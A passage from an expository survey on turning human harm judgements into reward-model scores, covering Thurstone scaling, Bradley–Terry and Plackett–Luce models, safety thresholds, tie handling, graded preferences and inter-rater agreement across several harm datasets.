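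One reply is that the test may show only that people are bad at noticing small differences. Someone holding two similar parcels may be unable to say which is heavier, even after a coin goes into one, but the parcels still have exact weights. Another reply is that different harms share features that people can compare, such as how long they last and how much help the victim needs. The ratings in *Beyond Harassment* give this some support. Most comparisons are also between answers to the same prompt, and those answers tend to risk similar harms.

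People in large surveys can rate very different harms on one scale, but they don't always agree on the order. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so the gaps in severity were much larger near the top than near the bottom. Which content people considered worse varied significantly between countries. People who are asked for a rating will give one even if they doubt that the harms are comparable, so these results don't refute the objection that they aren't. The differences between countries do suggest that a developer who uses one order worldwide will impose some people's priorities on others.

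Developers can avoid some of these comparisons by giving each topic its own scale. *BingoGuard* (2025) does this for content moderation, with self-harm levels that run from medical terms that are usually innocent to explicit instructions for suicide. Separate scales are easier to write, but level 3 for one topic may not be as bad as level 3 for another. *PKU-SafeRLHF* uses one scale for all topics and leaves some levels empty, such as the severe level for copyright and the minor level for human trafficking. Developers could also keep a single ranking but let raters decline to compare two answers, and record those cases separately from ties.

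## How comparisons become a harm score

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used only comparisons to put very different offences on a single scale. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and had to guess when the two seemed equally serious.

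Thurstone reasoned that the size of a majority shows how far apart two offences are in seriousness. If 90% of people say that A is worse than B, but only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C. To turn percentages into distances, Thurstone assumed that an offence's apparent seriousness varies around an average, following a normal distribution (a bell curve). The closer two averages are, the more often the milder offence seems worse. A table of the normal distribution then gives a distance for each percentage. A 90% majority corresponds to 1.28 units and a 55% majority to 0.13, so the first gap is about ten times the second.

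The scale reproduced the students' judgements fairly well. It implied that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. For some other pairs, the error reached 8 or 9 percentage points.

Thurstone's method also had weaknesses that still matter for scoring AI answers. The theory describes one person whose impressions vary, but the data came from 266 people who each judged each pair once, which Thurstone called a weak point. If 55% of the students were certain that forgery was worse than larceny and 45% were certain of the opposite, the scale would put the two offences close together even though no student was unsure. The scale also ranked rape as worse than homicide, although 56% of students said homicide was worse when they compared the two directly. This happened because of how the two compared with the other 17 offences.

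Unanimous judgments are also a problem, because the normal distribution gives no finite distance for a 100% majority. Trynes (1993) had 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand compare ten crimes, and they agreed unanimously or almost unanimously on so many pairs that the study needed a special scaling method. Raters comparing detailed instructions for a murder with a refusal would probably agree just as completely.

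### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a close relative of Thurstone's method, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The Bradley-Terry model differs from Thurstone's mainly in the shape of its curve, as the formulas in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) show. Thurstone used the normal distribution, while Bradley and Terry used the logistic distribution, which is easier to calculate.

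Only the gap between the two answers' scores affects which one a rater is likely to choose. With no gap, the rater is equally likely to choose either. With a gap of 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer. That chance rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which measures how badly they fit the rater's choice:

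loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 lower. Training on a pair raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with a strength equal to the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher and 0.73 when it scores 1 lower, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the most influence.

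Thurstone had 266 judgements of each pair, but a typical preference dataset has one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that a single judgement can't show how often people would choose one answer over the other. A reward model has to estimate this from similar pairs, so its scores depend partly on which pairs it treats as alike. Forced guesses are also harder to spot, because one person's guess looks the same as a firm judgement, whereas 266 people guessing would split almost evenly.

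*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limitations of the Bradley–Terry model. It can't represent ties or circular preferences, it gives an answer the same score whatever the alternatives are, and it uses one number to cover every quality that matters. The model also assumes that judgements are equally noisy for every pair. Thurstone's estimates suggest that they aren't, since the students' impressions of forgery varied about 40% more than their impressions of seduction.

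Harm judgements are probably the hardest kind to represent with a single number. Suppose again that a user wants revenge on a former partner. One answer helps expose the partner's secrets, another helps steal a small sum from them, and a third helps steal a large sum. Raters find exposure hard to compare with theft, so they split almost evenly, with 52.5% calling exposure less harmful than the small theft and the same share calling it less harmful than the large one. The two thefts are easier to compare, and 62% call the small one less harmful.

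If every pair has the same number of judgements, the best-fitting harmlessness scores are about 0.33 for the small theft, 0.27 for the exposure and 0 for the large theft. The small theft therefore ranks as the least harmful answer, although most raters who compared it directly with the exposure thought the exposure was less harmful. The numbers follow a worked example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), and Thurstone found the same kind of reversal for homicide and rape. It happens here because raters found one comparison easier than the others, which has nothing to do with how harmful the exposure is. Overruling such a small majority may do little damage, however.

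### Scoring a whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the answers still available.

Suppose the four answers about the neighbour's dog have harmlessness scores of 2 for the guided refusal, 1 for the bare refusal, 0 for the vague harmful answer and −1 for the detailed one.

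| Step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guided refusal first of four | 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 0.37) | 0.64 |
| Bare refusal first of the remaining three | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 0.37) | 0.67 |
| Vague answer ahead of the detailed one | 1 / (1 + 0.37) | 0.73 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%. Random guessing would produce this order about 4% of the time, so the scores carry a lot of information. More than two thirds of rankings would still differ from the expected order in at least one place.

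Plackett–Luce makes wrong predictions when some answers are nearly identical, which is common because language models often refuse in much the same words. Suppose half of all raters prefer a guided refusal to a bare one, so the two have equal scores. If the developer adds a second bare refusal that differs by a word or two, it gets the same score, and Plackett–Luce predicts that each of the three will come first a third of the time. But the raters who prefer guided refusals haven't changed their minds, so the guided refusal should still come first half the time.

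Many developers split each ranking into pairs and use Bradley–Terry instead of the Plackett–Luce formula, as Ouyang's team did for InstructGPT. If the six pairwise choices among the four answers were independent, the chance that all six would fit the expected order would be 29%, compared with 31% under Plackett–Luce. Some of the remaining probability goes to loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking task can't produce.

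In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the shortcut with using whole rankings. They proved that both methods approach the correct scores as the number of rankings grows, but with a lot of data, using whole rankings leaves less random error for the same number of rankings. The proof assumes that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, whereas real reward models also learn the features. Zhu and colleagues considered only short rankings because people struggle to compare many things at once. They cited advice to stop at seven, though some of Ouyang's raters ranked nine.

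The pairs from one ranking aren't independent because they share a rater, a prompt and answers. In a ranking of nine answers, each appears in eight pairs, so a rater who misreads one could make eight wrong choices. The eight choices between neighbouring answers also determine the other 28. If a developer counted each pair separately, a ranking of nine would have six times the weight of a ranking of four (36 pairs against 6). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers typically average the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so that every prompt counts equally. That probably overcorrects, because a ranking of nine contains more information than a ranking of four, though not six times as much.

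More comparisons don't help if they leave out the answers that matter. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which choosing the option with the highest estimated score gives poor results no matter how many comparisons are collected. Lowering the scores of options that the data cover poorly solves the problem. Harm data can have similar gaps. For example, Anthropic's red teaming produced few comparisons between good refusals.

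### The missing zero

Adding 100 to all four scores in the dog example would give 102, 101, 100 and 99. The gaps between scores would stay the same, and so would every probability in both the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models. Since both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, the comparisons can't show where safe answers end and unsafe ones begin.

Raters usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. An answer about poisoning a dog and an answer about training one could both score −1 without being equally harmful. In practice, one reward model scores the answers to all the prompts, which probably keeps scores roughly comparable across prompts, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

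Researchers often choose a scale's zero point for convenience. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, the offence the students judged least serious, and Zhu and colleagues required their model's parameters to add up to zero. Neither choice was based on what is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before anyone uses the scores to block unsafe answers.

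For *Llama 2*, Meta converted safety scores to a range from 0 to 1 and, after testing, chose 0.15 as the cut-off for unsafe answers. On the test set, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of all the unsafe answers fell below it. The cut-off corresponds to about −1.7 on the original scale, far from the zero that a developer might have assumed.

Dai and colleagues built the line into their cost model by adding verdicts to the comparisons. Writing C for an answer's cost (higher means more harmful) and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the loss for one pair is

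loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

where s is +1 if raters judged the answer harmful and −1 if they judged it harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The other two push the cost of every harmful answer above zero and the cost of every harmless one below it.

Suppose the vague answer about the dog has a harm score of 1 and the detailed one a score of 2, and raters judged both harmful. The comparison term is 0.31 and the verdict terms are 0.31 and 0.13, for a total of 0.75. Lowering both scores by 3, to −2 and −1, leaves the comparison term at 0.31 but raises the verdict terms to 2.13 and 1.31. The total rises to 3.75, which means a much worse fit.

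Dai and colleagues show that the safe-or-unsafe verdicts can also be treated as comparisons. They imagine an extra answer on the border between safe and unsafe, with a harm score of zero. Calling an answer harmful then means ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one. This assumes that raters apply the same border to every prompt, and that their verdicts are more consistent the further an answer is from it.

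On test data from the first round of training, the cost model put 96% of answers on the correct side of zero and ordered 74% of pairs correctly. On data combined from all three rounds, the figures were 86% and 70%.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can outweigh the safe/unsafe verdicts. If raters judge two answers safe but one slightly more harmful, the comparison pushes that answer's harm score up, possibly past zero and into the unsafe range. Comparisons can also outnumber verdicts, since five answers get five verdicts but form ten pairs. In their example, there are two comparisons for every verdict and the safer answer scores −0.9, which leaves the more harmful one at about +0.1, even though raters judged it safe.

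Unlike the example, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' verdicts every time a pair appears, so the verdict on an answer that appears in four pairs counts four times. With this weighting, the comparison raises the second answer's score and the verdict lowers it until the two effects balance at −0.45. That is halfway between the safer answer's score and zero, so the second answer is still scored as safe.

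Pandit and colleagues also report actual mistakes by the cost model. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply saying that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The researchers attribute such errors to keywords. Their alternative uses only safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which set a clear line but, as they acknowledge, leave out degrees of harm.

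Even when zero correctly separates safe answers from harmful ones, training can still allow harmful answers. Dai and colleagues limited only the average cost, because a limit on every answer was hard to guarantee. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". A refusal with a cost of −3 and a harmful answer with a cost of +2 average −0.5, which meets the limit. The refusal's cost depends partly on comparisons between safe answers, so a rater's preference for one refusal over another can allow a harmful answer elsewhere.

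### What a tie means

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a rater who thinks two answers are equally harmful. Statisticians proposed two ways to add one, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts both for training language models. One, from Rao and Kupper (1967), assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold, t. The probability of choosing A then becomes σ(a − b − t).

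In the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's depends only on their scores. Davidson designed his 1970 model to keep this ratio when ties are allowed, which the Rao–Kupper model does not do. His model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning (the square root of their product).

Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time. With that setting, the models give these rounded percentages:

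| Gap in favour of A | Bradley–Terry: A / B | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 73 / 27 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
| 3 | 95 / 5 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 67 / 30 / 3 |

Both models treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close. This makes sense for two bare refusals, but less sense if a rater declares a tie between exposing someone's secrets and stealing because they can't compare the two harms. Training would pull the two scores together, although the rater never said the harms were similar.

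It is hard to know which model fits harm judgements better, because few datasets contain ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human preference data with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

### Using the strength of a preference

Meta's graded choices are the opposite case, in which raters say that the gap is large. *Llama 2* uses the grade by subtracting a margin, m, inside the loss:

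loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

A score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The higher loss is the same as equal scores would give without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. Stronger preferences get larger margins. The formula has the same form as Rao and Kupper's, except that their threshold is the same for every pair.

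Raters supply the order of the grades, but the developer sets the size of each margin. *UltraFeedback* (2023) took margins from the difference between two answers' ratings and rescaled them to between 0 and 1, because its datasets used different scales. Meta later removed the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), improvements diminished once there was more data.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose defining each grade by the share of people who would prefer the answer. In their example, "slightly better" means 75%. The loss becomes a weighted average of the losses for the two opposite choices, with weight z on one and 1 − z on the other. For "slightly better", z is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when the gap between the answers' scores is 1.1, which gives a 75% chance of preference. With a margin, the loss keeps falling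 as the gap widens, so a "slightly better" answer could end up far ahead. The weighted loss corrects gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. It also handles ties, with z at 0.5, without a separate model.

Liu and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on finer labels is less prone to fit random noise in its training data than one trained on simple choices. The proof requires raters' labels to be correct on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer an answer and raters can say only "better", "same" or "worse", the labels would average out correctly if 60% of raters said "better" and 40% said "same". To support this assumption, the researchers cite a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

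Averaging may work less well for harm judgements than for guesses of the ox's weight. The ox's weight didn't depend on who was guessing, but raters from one country may all lean the same way on whether advice about joining a protest is harmful. More importantly, "much more harmful" usually describes the size of the harm, not the share of people who would agree. Nearly everyone might agree that an answer is worse with a mild insult than without it, but few would call it much worse.

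The two are related, though. Stronger preferences were at least easier for Meta's safety reward model to predict. It matched the rater's choice in 94% of the pairs marked "significantly better" and 55% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show whether the assumption holds, because a reward model generated the graded labels in a way that satisfied it.

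### Can orderings settle trade-offs?

A developer choosing between two versions of a model has to compare improvements on different prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one version corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer, and the other slightly improves two other answers, which is worth 0.2 units each. The rankings show only that the second version did better on two of the three prompts.

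Researchers have proved that no training method can always find the developer's preferred model if it has only orderings of answers to the same prompt. Different sets of priorities can produce identical orderings, and the best model for one set may be a poor model for another, so collecting more orderings of the same kind doesn't help.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A larger majority produces a larger gap, but the size of a majority doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice, so both improvements would get similarly large gaps. This is a serious problem for harm scores, because a gap of 3 means that raters almost always agree, whether the harm is an insult or a death.

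The theorem rules out always finding the best model, but a developer might still find a good one most of the time. It also doesn't cover comparisons between answers to different prompts. For example, a rater could say whether it is more important to fix an answer about poisoning a dog or one that insults the user. This would still be an ordering, but it would give information about priorities. Severity levels give similar information, though more crudely.

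Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five raters made more than 25,000 of these judgements in total, on pairs drawn from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The amounts were hypothetical. Raters said each pair took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice.

The researchers present two findings as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but neither is decisive. The first is that the amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. However, the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes noise in judging a given pair, not how quality differences vary across thousands of pairs. The second is that a model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. A model trained to predict amounts should be better at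 predicting them, but this result does show that the amounts contain consistent information that the choices lack.

Money is an awkward measure of harm because the person offering it usually isn't the one who would suffer. Someone who has never owned a dog might offer very little to prevent one from being poisoned. Richer people can also offer more, so Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by how widely they vary. This reduces the effect of wealth, but it also hides the difference between a rater who cares a great deal about harm and one who hardly cares.

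## How far raters agree on verdicts and on orderings

The less often raters agree, the more the reward models trained on their separate judgements will differ. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues collected an average of more than three verdicts on each question-and-answer pair. Raters gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict 81.68% of the time. They agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62.39% of the time.

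These figures are agreement rates, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Raters seem to agree more on verdicts than on orderings, but an agreement rate can mislead because people who guess also agree some of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected agreement removes the part that guessing would produce. The most common measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

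Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, works for any number of raters and can count a small disagreement on a scale as less serious than a large one.

BeaverTails raters called 55.36% of answers unsafe and 44.64% safe. Two people guessing at those rates would both say "unsafe" 30.6% of the time (0.5536 × 0.5536) and both say "safe" 19.9% of the time (0.4464 × 0.4464), so they would agree on 50.6% of answers. Two people guessing which of two answers is more harmful would agree half the time.

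| | Verdicts | Harmlessness order | Helpfulness order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 81.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Chance agreement | 50.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Correcting for chance makes the gap look larger, with a kappa for verdicts almost three times the kappa for harmlessness orderings. These kappas are estimates that assume all raters called answers unsafe at about the same rate, ties were rare, and the ordering figures measure agreement on pairs of answers. If the harmlessness figure instead measured agreement on complete rankings of three answers, chance agreement would be one in six and kappa would be 0.53. Pairs are more likely, because Ji and colleagues report their preference data as comparisons between two answers.

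An agreement rate also gives a rough idea of how reliable one rater is. Suppose every pair of answers has a usual order, which most raters would choose, and each rater picks it with probability p. Two raters agree if they both pick the usual order or both pick the other one, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 60.91% gives a p of about 0.73. The same calculation for verdicts gives 0.90.

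This assumes all pairs are equally hard, which is the most favourable case. At the other extreme, raters might all agree on 22% of pairs and guess on the rest. They would still agree about 61% of the time (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5), but the average rater would pick the usual order only 61% of the time.

The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more judgements. If each rater picks the usual order 73% of the time on every pair, a majority of three will pick it about 82% of the time and a majority of five about 88%. If raters are guessing on most pairs, adding raters will only make it clearer that those pairs have no usual order.

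### Harder task or closer pairs?

Raters may have agreed more on verdicts (82%) than on orderings (61%) because BeaverTails had more answers that were clearly safe or unsafe than pairs that clearly differed in harmfulness. The gap therefore doesn't prove that ordering is harder than giving verdicts. One small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the answers, and raters compared several of its answers to the same question. Ji and colleagues set the model to produce varied answers, but many pairs were probably still similar.

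The four answers about the neighbour's dog, which had harmlessness scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the earlier example, show how much agreement could depend on the gap between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each rater would have a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring of two answers one point apart, so two raters would agree on their order 61% of the time. They would agree 79% of the time on answers two points apart, and 91% of the time on the guided refusal and the detailed harmful answer, which are three points apart. The raters are equally careful in all three cases. A dataset made up entirely of pairs one point apart would have about the same agreement rate as BeaverTails.

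The rule that every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one complicates this explanation. When a pair had one safe answer and one unsafe one, raters only had to read the verdicts attached to the answers to order them, so they should have agreed on nearly all of these pairs.

If the verdicts on the two answers were independent, 49% of pairs would be mixed (2 × 0.5536 × 0.4464). If raters agreed on all of those pairs, they would have agreed on only 23% of the others, far less than if they had guessed, so something in this calculation must be wrong.

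The assumption of independence is the most likely source of error, because answers to the same question tend to get the same verdict. Only 18% of Meta's safety pairs were mixed, with a different verdict for each answer. If BeaverTails had the same share and raters agreed on all the mixed pairs, they would have agreed on 52% of the rest, which is barely better than guessing. That would be a much worse result than one would infer from 61%, because developers most need an ordering when both answers get the same verdict.

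The raters may also have disagreed on mixed pairs, either because some rejected a verdict or because they broke the rule by mistake. If so, agreement on pairs with the same verdict was higher than 52%. Separate agreement rates for the two kinds of pairs would show whether raters disagreed on mixed pairs.

Anthropic's 2022 data provides a comparison without such a rule. The company's researchers and its raters agreed on 63% of about 320 pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26. With so few pairs, the true rate could easily be 5 points higher or lower, so it is not clearly different from the BeaverTails figure. The sample included pairs about helpfulness as well as harm, and the researchers suspected that it was unusually difficult.

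Close pairs are a less convincing explanation for the disagreement here, because Anthropic had already dropped the weakest preferences. But its raters worked without a definition of harm, so they and the researchers may have applied different standards.

### Experiments that change the format

A fair test of format would have the same people judge the same answers in both ways. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close. They had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, half from the harmlessness set, with two students labelling each pair. Each student rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5. In a separate session, the student compared the same answers in pairs and either said which was better, and whether by a little or a lot, or chose "neither".

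The researchers turned the single ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. This let them compare the two formats directly:

| Agreement between two students | Rated singly | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result, with "neither" as a possible result | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa for the winner | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the rating or the strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |

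Pairs produced more matching results but also more direct contradictions. After correction for chance, the difference was negligible, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference data was of higher quality.

However, students' ratings matched their own choices for only 60% of pairs. The pairs that caused large disagreements also mostly differed between the two formats, with an overlap of about 25%. Pooling the labels from both formats did not raise agreement overall.

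These results also show why raw agreement rates from different projects are hard to compare. The students agreed 59% of the time, slightly less than the 61% for BeaverTails, but they had three options and so were less likely to agree by chance. They chose one answer 43% of the time, the other 37% and neither 20%, which gives a chance agreement of 36%. Their ordinary kappa is then about 0.36, well above the 0.22 for BeaverTails.

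The study's main weakness as evidence about harm is that students rated "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined. A student could have preferred an answer because it was safer, more useful or more accurate. A clear standard for harmlessness might help one format more than the other.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported a larger conflict between formats. They collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between two answers, with ties allowed. Raters considered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness together. The two formats gave the same result in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons, which the researchers called an inconsistency problem.

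Most disagreements between the two formats involve a tie. In 45% of comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while in 14.2% they picked opposite winners. An integer scale often produces ties because two answers can both deserve a 6 without being equally good.

The researchers scored agreement between people more leniently than agreement between formats. They compared one rater's choice with the majority of three others and gave half a point when only one side recorded a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring rule would raise agreement between formats from 40.6% to about 63%, so changing the format reduced agreement about as much as changing the rater. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a majority of three is more reliable than one person, but calling this an "inconsistency problem" seems too strong.

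When rating answers singly and comparing them in pairs both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that the two answers tended to be closer in quality when the formats disagreed, and suggested that raters then relied on particular qualities to decide. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers singly marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

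### Evidence from hate speech

Labeling hate speech is closer to judging harm, although the texts in this research are social media posts instead of answers to a prompt. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) had people label 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways. They said whether each tweet contained hate speech, placed it on a five-step scale from positive to openly inciting hatred or violence, and compared tweets using best-worst scaling. In best-worst scaling, people see several items, usually four, and pick the most and least extreme.

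At least three people judged each item. They agreed completely on about 70% of tweets in the yes-or-no task, 25% on the five-step scale and 40% with best-worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, since a five-step scale gives people more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question does.

Chance alone could produce most of even the 70% agreement, because only about 16% of the tweets counted as hateful. If three people independently labeled 16% of the tweets hateful at random, they would all agree about 60% of the time (0.84³ + 0.16³).

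The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each set of labels, after converting the scale and best-worst scores into yes-or-no labels. They favoured best-worst scaling, which gave the highest F1 score, 0.644 against 0.627 for the yes-or-no labels. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. But that result used a cut-off that marked about 45% of tweets as hateful, which gave the classifier many more hateful examples to learn from. With the cut-off that brought the share of hateful tweets closest to that in the yes-or-no task, best-worst scaling scored 0.601. It was also the most expensive format and took the longest.

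For the larger *Ruddit* project (2021), Hada, Sudhir and colleagues had 725 people in the United States judge 6,000 Reddit comments with best-worst scaling. Raters saw four comments at a time and picked the most and least offensive, which orders five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Each comment appeared in eight groups of four, and six people judged each group, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score was the share of judgements in which people picked it as most offensive minus the share in which they picked it as least offensive.

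Hada and colleagues randomly divided the judgements into halves, calculated scores from each half and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was 0.88. They did this instead of using kappa or alpha because, as in Thurstone's method, disagreement helps to show which items are close together.

That figure describes the reliability of an average, so it shouldn't be set beside the agreement of two raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, shows how much averaging helps. If one judgement has reliability r, the average of n judgements has reliability

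nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each half of the Ruddit data had about 24 judgements per comment. If those judgements were independent, a reliability of 0.24 per judgement would produce the correlation of 0.88 between the halves. Individual raters may therefore have been about as inconsistent as those in BeaverTails.

Ruddit had other advantages. Its comments ranged from supportive messages to serious abuse, so many comparisons were easy. The researchers also inserted questions with known answers and discarded all the work of anyone who got more than 30% wrong. The researchers cite a 2017 experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad in which best-worst scaling produced more reliable scores than rating scales, but they did not test a rating scale on the Ruddit comments.

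Raters can also agree poorly on yes-or-no labels. In an experiment described in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, two groups judged possibly hateful messages, and only one group read a definition first. The definition changed people's opinions somewhat, but reliability stayed very low. A pilot in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) suggested that raters agreed more when they used several layers of labels, none of them "hate speech" itself, than when they gave a single yes-or-no label. Detailed categories probably contribute to the high agreement on BeaverTails verdicts. After Ji and colleagues made the verdict a separate first stage built around those categories, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%.

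### Rankings with a "not harmful" label

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of harm itself in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* Seventeen pairs of students judged answers from three small models to 984 prompts. They gave 0 to any answer that was not harmful and ranked the others from least to most harmful, without ties. Each pair agreed on one set of labels, so the data can't be used to measure how often the two students disagreed. Two experts labelled 85 of the prompts as a check.

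Kappa and alpha don't suit these labels, because the meaning of each label depends on the labels given to the other answers. A 1 marks the least harmful answer when all three are harmful, but the most harmful answer when the other two get 0. Atil and colleagues therefore used rank-biased overlap, which compares the top item in two lists, then the top two, and so on, and averages the overlap. The students and experts scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

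The measure doesn't correct for chance, so agreement may be weaker than the moderate level this score suggests. With three ranked answers and equal weight at each step, two random orders overlap on average by a third at the first step, two thirds at the second and completely at the third, which gives a score of 0.67. Labels of 0 shorten the lists and change this baseline, so the students may well have done better than chance, but the score alone can't show whether they did.

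### Agreeing on the order but not the severity

Comparisons should help most when raters share an order but use a scale differently. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), part of Microsoft's work on harms to disabled people, provides an example. Four raters, with experience of disability among them, judged 175 prompts in 12 categories, such as dangerous advice, stereotyping and pity. They rated each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Separately, they rated the urgency of a response, the legal consequences and the harm to the person as mild, moderate or severe.

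The raters agreed only moderately on these three aspects of severity, with alphas between 0.43 and 0.56. Their median harm ratings also varied widely, from 2 to 4. Yet they ranked the 12 categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A strict rater who gives three categories 3, 4 and 5 and a lenient one who gives them 1, 2 and 3 disagree on every rating but rank the categories in the same order.

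This is good evidence that raters can share priorities while disagreeing about absolute severity, but it does not show that they would agree on the order of two answers. Each category contained 10 to 32 prompts, so its average smoothed out much of the disagreement about individual prompts. The average of 16 independent ratings, for example, has a quarter of the random error of a single rating. The ranking was also of different kinds of request, whereas answers to the same prompt usually belong to the same category and differ in subtler ways.

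The correlation of 0.99 also fits poorly with another of the study's findings. Kim and colleagues say that each rater's highest-rated categories matched their own experience of disability. But in a ranking of 12 categories, a correlation that high allows little more than one swap between adjacent categories, so any such differences between raters must have been small.

The raters agreed much less about actual answers. Two raters labelled each of 525 answers harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143 of them, so agreement was 73%. The average kappa was only 0.31, because most answers were safe and two raters would often both have said "safe" by chance. Raters agreed least about pity and about answers that ignored someone's disability, and most about physical harm and stereotyping. Nobody ranked the answers, so the study can't show whether ranking them would have worked better.

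### How the choice of items changes agreement

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Van Doren and Ford report an alpha of about 0.80 for harm ratings on a five-point scale, far higher than most of the figures above. Seventeen trained raters judged 2,904 answers from four models, with about 16 ratings per answer. Roughly 62% of the answers from Pixtral 12B were harmful, compared with about 11% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.5. When answers vary this much in harmfulness, raters will agree on many of them if they can tell a refusal from detailed help with a crime.

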